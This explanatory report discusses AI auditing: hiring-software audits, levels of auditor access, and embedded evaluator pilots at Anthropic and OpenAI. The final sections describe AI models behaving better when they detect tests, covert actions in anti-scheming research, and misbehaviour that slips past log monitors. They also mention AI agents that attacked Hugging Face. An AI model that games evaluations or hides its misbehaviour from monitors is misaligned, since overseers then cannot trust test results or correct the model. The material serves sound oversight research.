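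Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI systems than for textile plants. Pollution auditors take much the same samples at every plant, whereas someone who can assess a CV-ranking tool may know little about tumour detection. A regulator would need to draw from a pool of auditors qualified for each kind of system, and some pools may be very small. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. These would suit complex AI systems but would also give auditor and client time to grow close, as happened at PIP.

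Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they expected penalties. A low impact ratio carries no penalty under Local Law 144, so more truthful audits in New York might change the published numbers without changing the hiring tools.

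## What auditors learn from inside access to code and models

Two makers of hiring software invited auditors in before any law required it. In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University read the source code of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with computer games. That December, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) completed a report on HireVue, which sells software for video interviews. Both companies got a favourable sentence they could quote, but the two audits were very different.

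### How researchers audited pymetrics

Pymetrics trained a model for each employer and promised that none would break the four-fifths rule. It checked each model's lowest impact ratio and, if that was below 0.8, trained another model. If no model passed, Pymetrics didn't give the employer one.

Wilson et al. (2021) and Pymetrics agreed that the audit would answer five questions about this promise: whether the code carried out the test correctly, whether the models used applicants' sex or race as an input, whether an employee could get around the test, whether the company had safeguards against that, and whether the assumptions behind the test were sound. The researchers read the code, ran statistical tests and considered how staff might make mistakes or cheat. They called it a "cooperative audit" because Pymetrics employees explained the software and supplied information on request.

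Code and training records can reveal problems that don't appear in the final model's test results. Suppose a vendor keeps retraining until a model passes a fairness test, and each unfair model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one unfair model passes in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An auditor who sees only that model's results will find a ratio above 0.8. An auditor who also has the training records can count the failed attempts and test the final model on new applicants.

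The researchers concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes this verdict and presents the case as an example of accountability done well. The company opened itself to real scrutiny, but the audit tested only whether the company kept its own promise. It did not establish that people who do well at the games do well at the job, or that the four-fifths rule is strict enough.

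Pymetrics paid for the audit. The researchers arranged that the payment would not depend on the result and that they could publish an unfavourable one after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. These terms gave the auditors less reason to please pymetrics, although the company had chosen its auditors. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, so the paper is partly the company's own account of its tool.

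### What ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered

In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced ORCAA's conclusion that its "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The headline said the company led the industry in the transparent and ethical use of AI in hiring. But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. A hospital that used a custom assessment to hire experienced nurses could learn little from it. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* pointed out this limited scope at the time.

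ORCAA asked people inside and outside HireVue what could go wrong. HireVue's Lindsey Zuloaga told Fortune (2021) that she was struck by how many kinds of people the auditors sought out. Such conversations can uncover a harm that nobody thought to measure, such as software transcribing some accents badly, but someone still has to measure how often it happens. ORCAA's report also described steps HireVue was taking to address the findings, which a reader would not guess from the phrase "work as advertised".

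HireVue had a reasonable explanation for auditing only one type of assessment. HireVue's *Industry leadership* says that this was a complex and challenging case that would provide valuable lessons about fairness. The announcement called it a "representative use case", indicating that ORCAA had not examined everything. HireVue also said that it discarded data sets that led to unequal outcomes between groups, and that only about 20% of its customers used the predictive software.

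If a company can afford to audit only one product, a difficult and typical one is a good choice, but applying the result to other products still requires evidence that they work the same way. An audit of whether a product works "as advertised" is also limited because it tests the product against the company's own claims. Brookings examined early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and concluded that audits will not produce accountability without standards that a regulator enforces.

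### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might reveal about the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see the outputs | A CV drops 40 places when the auditor adds a career break |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | The tool is almost undecided between two applicants it ranks far apart |
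| White-box | Examine and alter the model's parameters, or retrain it | The model works out applicants' sex from their hobbies and uses it |
| Outside-the-box | See code, training data, documents and internal test results, and question staff | The vendor discarded nine versions before one passed its bias test |

White-box access lets auditors run more tests and stronger ones. With the model's parameters, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input will change the output most, instead of guessing. They can also briefly retrain a chatbot to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse requests for it. Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a fault to its cause, such as a batch of mislabelled CVs.

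Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work on the company's premises, or send instructions to a server that runs the analysis without releasing the parameters. These arrangements address much of the theft problem, but auditors will still know any secret training methods they have seen.

Cen and Alur recommend black-box access, which lets auditors query a system without seeing inside it, as the minimum for every audit, partly because it protects secrets and makes audits easier to standardise. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts by assuming, for example, that the tool complies, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Further access should depend on what evidence the claim requires. An auditor can compare how a tool ranks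 men's and women's CVs with queries alone, but needs the vendor's records to learn whether managers knew about a gap before they released the tool.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants external evaluators of the most advanced models to have access to more than the finished product. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A test just before release would have come too late. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model.

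### What EU law asks of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act does not require conformity assessment for general-purpose AI models. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool will have to assess the tool, but the company that supplies the tool's language model has no equivalent procedure. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it and test it against attacks, but may do this itself.

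Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires both a signatory's own staff and qualified independent evaluators to assess systemic risks. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the latter case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

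Under the Code, the company chooses its evaluators, as vendors usually choose their notified bodies. The company reports on the evaluations to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. This would give an evaluator a legal right of access that no voluntary agreement provides.

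### METR's work inside Anthropic

The most extensive access so far has come from agreements between AI companies and evaluators. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but the nonprofit evaluator METR got more access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

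METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim in May but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the claim only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

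In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited publication rights. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes METR's terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was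 justified.

Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or decline to have one.

The first large result appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the development of more AI. This matters for safety because very fast progress would leave less time to notice and correct a dangerous model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount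 and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

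Most of this work required more than public data, but readers cannot check much of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, which began two months before the October announcement, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it later described. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

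METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that could veto reports might well have blocked that finding. Outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of the evidence behind its conclusions, so they depend on its competence and honesty as shareholders depend on a financial auditor's.

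### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations and gave each its own task in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) gives much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and two of the assessors have published their own terms.

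| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training versions, training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
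| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with OpenAI. Apollo is committing six people, who will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

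That rule protects OpenAI from publishing a misunderstanding as fact. It also means that an employee's warning, the kind of lead that could have exposed PIP, may become public only if the company endorses it or a document supports it.

The Transluce pilot is smaller. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn of problems that Transluce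 cannot make public.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Debugging a model from the inside may do more for safety than another report, but someone who helps fix a system is poorly placed to certify it. For that reason, certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to suggest solutions.

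Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

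OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a first attempt, and auditors can still answer narrow questions with limited access. Transluce does not need the company's messages to find out whether a test for deception misses obvious lies, though METR would probably need them to find out whether managers ignored a warning. None of the four appears to have published findings from the pilot yet, so it is too early to know whether the restrictions will prevent important conclusions or just slow the work.

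Reuters found in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Some redaction is defensible, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Readers can judge a redacted report much better if the evaluator is allowed to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR, Apollo and Transluce all negotiated some version of that right.

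### The White House deadline

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

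A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before anyone has settled the standards for the controls that auditor might check. The commitment does not by itself set how much an auditor may see or publish, or who pays. Companies could therefore make very different arrangements and all truthfully say they have an independent auditor.

The lack of agreed criteria may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies seldom make standardised safety claims that can be shown to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies should publish their evidence so that the field can develop standards. An auditor can still do useful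 work before then, as METR did with the staff survey, but its report will be closer to an expert opinion than to a pass or fail.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to let readers tell a brief product test from a deep investigation of a company. The claims below are invented examples of what each level might support.

| Level | How the auditor works | Example of a claim |
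|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and takes much of what the company says on trust | "In three weeks of tests, the version the company gave us did not help anyone make a nerve agent." |
| AAL-2 | Gets deeper access, looks at the whole organisation and checks important statements against other evidence | "Records and interviews confirm that the company applies its safeguards to internal use as well as to public products." |
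| AAL-3 | Follows the company over time and relies much less on its cooperation | "All year, the company followed its own rules on when to halt training." |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, by methods that would detect serious deception | "The company did not secretly train a model larger than the agreed limit." |

The claim at AAL-1 could be true even if the company gave the auditor a safer version of its system than the one it sells. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule this out, perhaps by checking the computing hardware directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

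On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with a few models look like AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic has features of AAL-2, because METR compared internal data with interviews and examined how the company develops AI. But the assessment covered one question about one company, and nothing suggests that METR could have detected a determined effort to mislead it.

### Behaviour that tests miss

Even an auditor with full access to a model can run only a limited number of tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000. Test results are even less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

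Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of real tasks, recognises a proportion *q* of tests as tests, and always behaves well when it does. The auditor will then observe a failure rate of only

(1 − *q*) × *p*

If *p* is one in 1,000 and the model recognises 90% of the tests, the observed rate is one in 10,000. The chance of finding nothing in 3,000 tests then rises from about 5% to 74%. If the model recognises every test, testing will not reveal the behaviour.

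Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their chains of thought that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

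A model can behave better in apparent tests than elsewhere without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Cotra raises a related doubt about published safety benchmarks, since it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark.

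A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and inside access helps auditors check for this. They can read its chain of thought for signs of suspicion, although the model may not write down everything that influences it. With white-box access, they can also look for the internal pattern that accompanies the suspicion, suppress it and rerun the test. If the model then misbehaves more, the original result was too favourable, unless suppressing the pattern disrupted the model in some other way.

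Auditors can also study what the model does when nobody is testing it. If a company's staff have used a model for ten million tasks and it misbehaves in one of every million, the logs should contain about ten cases. Nobody can read ten million records, so companies use automated monitors to flag suspicious ones, and the auditor needs to know how many cases the monitors miss. The auditor can estimate this by planting 100 known examples of misbehaviour in the logs. If the monitors flag 60 of them and also flag six real cases, the logs probably contain about ten real cases in total. That estimate will be too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted examples, which is likely if the model is trying to hide it.
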